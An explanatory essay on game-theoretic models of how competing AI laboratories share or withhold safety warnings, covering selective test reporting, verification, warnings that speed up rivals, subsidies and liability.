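Some of the most important listeners are other AI companies, which can easily read a rival's warning as an advertisement, because a model has to be capable to be so dangerous. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and that the company would restrict access to the model and help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

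*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyses distrust between two competing laboratories, each with a private warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Fear of losing their place in the race may lead both to set their thresholds for action so high that even a compelling warning produces no joint response. Selecting evidence to exaggerate a danger can also backfire, because the rival stops trusting what it is shown.

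A rival should give less weight to a failed safety test if the laboratory chose which result to show. Suppose that a dangerous model fails half of all safety tests, a safe model fails one in ten, and the rival initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If the rival sees the result of one test chosen at random, and the model failed, it should raise its estimate to 36%. But if the laboratory ran ten tests and shows only a failure, the estimate should rise only to about 15%, because even a safe model would fail at least one of the ten about 65% of the time. The laboratory can avoid this problem by publishing its list of tests in advance and reporting every result.

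In the model, a warning is also most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it, because the rival would soon find out if the laboratory had exaggerated. This suggests that warnings will work best between companies with similar AI models, which can repeat each other's tests, and worst when one company is far ahead. In that case, an outside body with access to the leader's model could do the checking.

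Even a verified warning can make matters worse by revealing progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can prove it has found a danger and a rival deciding whether to speed up its own research. The proof makes speeding up look riskier, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead. Advanced laboratories in the model have more to lose from a faster rival, so they withhold warnings more often. The absence of a warning from the leading company is therefore only weak evidence that it has found no danger.

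Suppose 60% of laboratories with evidence of a danger are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance of facing an advanced one is at least 50%. A faster rival lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 4 units and a less advanced one's by 2. Preparing the evidence lowers the laboratory's payoff by between 0 and 20 units. In Ding's formulas, the results depend on how much the laboratory gains from warning.

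| | Gain of 4 | Gain of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 10% | 15% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 15% | 22.5% |
| Warnings that make the rival speed up | 50% | 75% |
| Warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a laboratory warns and the rival speeds up | 6% | 13.5% |

Raising the gain from 4 to 6 with a subsidy would produce 50% more warnings, but would more than double the chance of a warning that speeds up the race. Someone who checked only the number and quality of warnings would miss this, because the share from advanced laboratories stays the same. Ding proves that a laboratory's warnings reduce the overall risk when its only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Outside payments can remove that guarantee. They help only if the laboratory has little to lose from an accident, and even then they should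 be limited. Adding a confidential channel, through which only a few people learn of the danger, can make rivals less likely to respond to each public warning by speeding up.

These are theoretical results, and Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Ding's model also assumes that the rival could still catch up. If it couldn't, news of the leader's progress might discourage it instead.

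Stronger evidence of danger won't necessarily slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a limited disaster would change little if the winner still took everything, and that it could speed up a competitor who believed its own system was safer. In its model, a disaster slows the race only if governments respond by changing the payoffs, for example by making companies liable for the harm. Laboratories could also agree in advance which test results would make them all slow down and who would verify those results, so that each would know that acting on a warning wouldn't mean falling behind.
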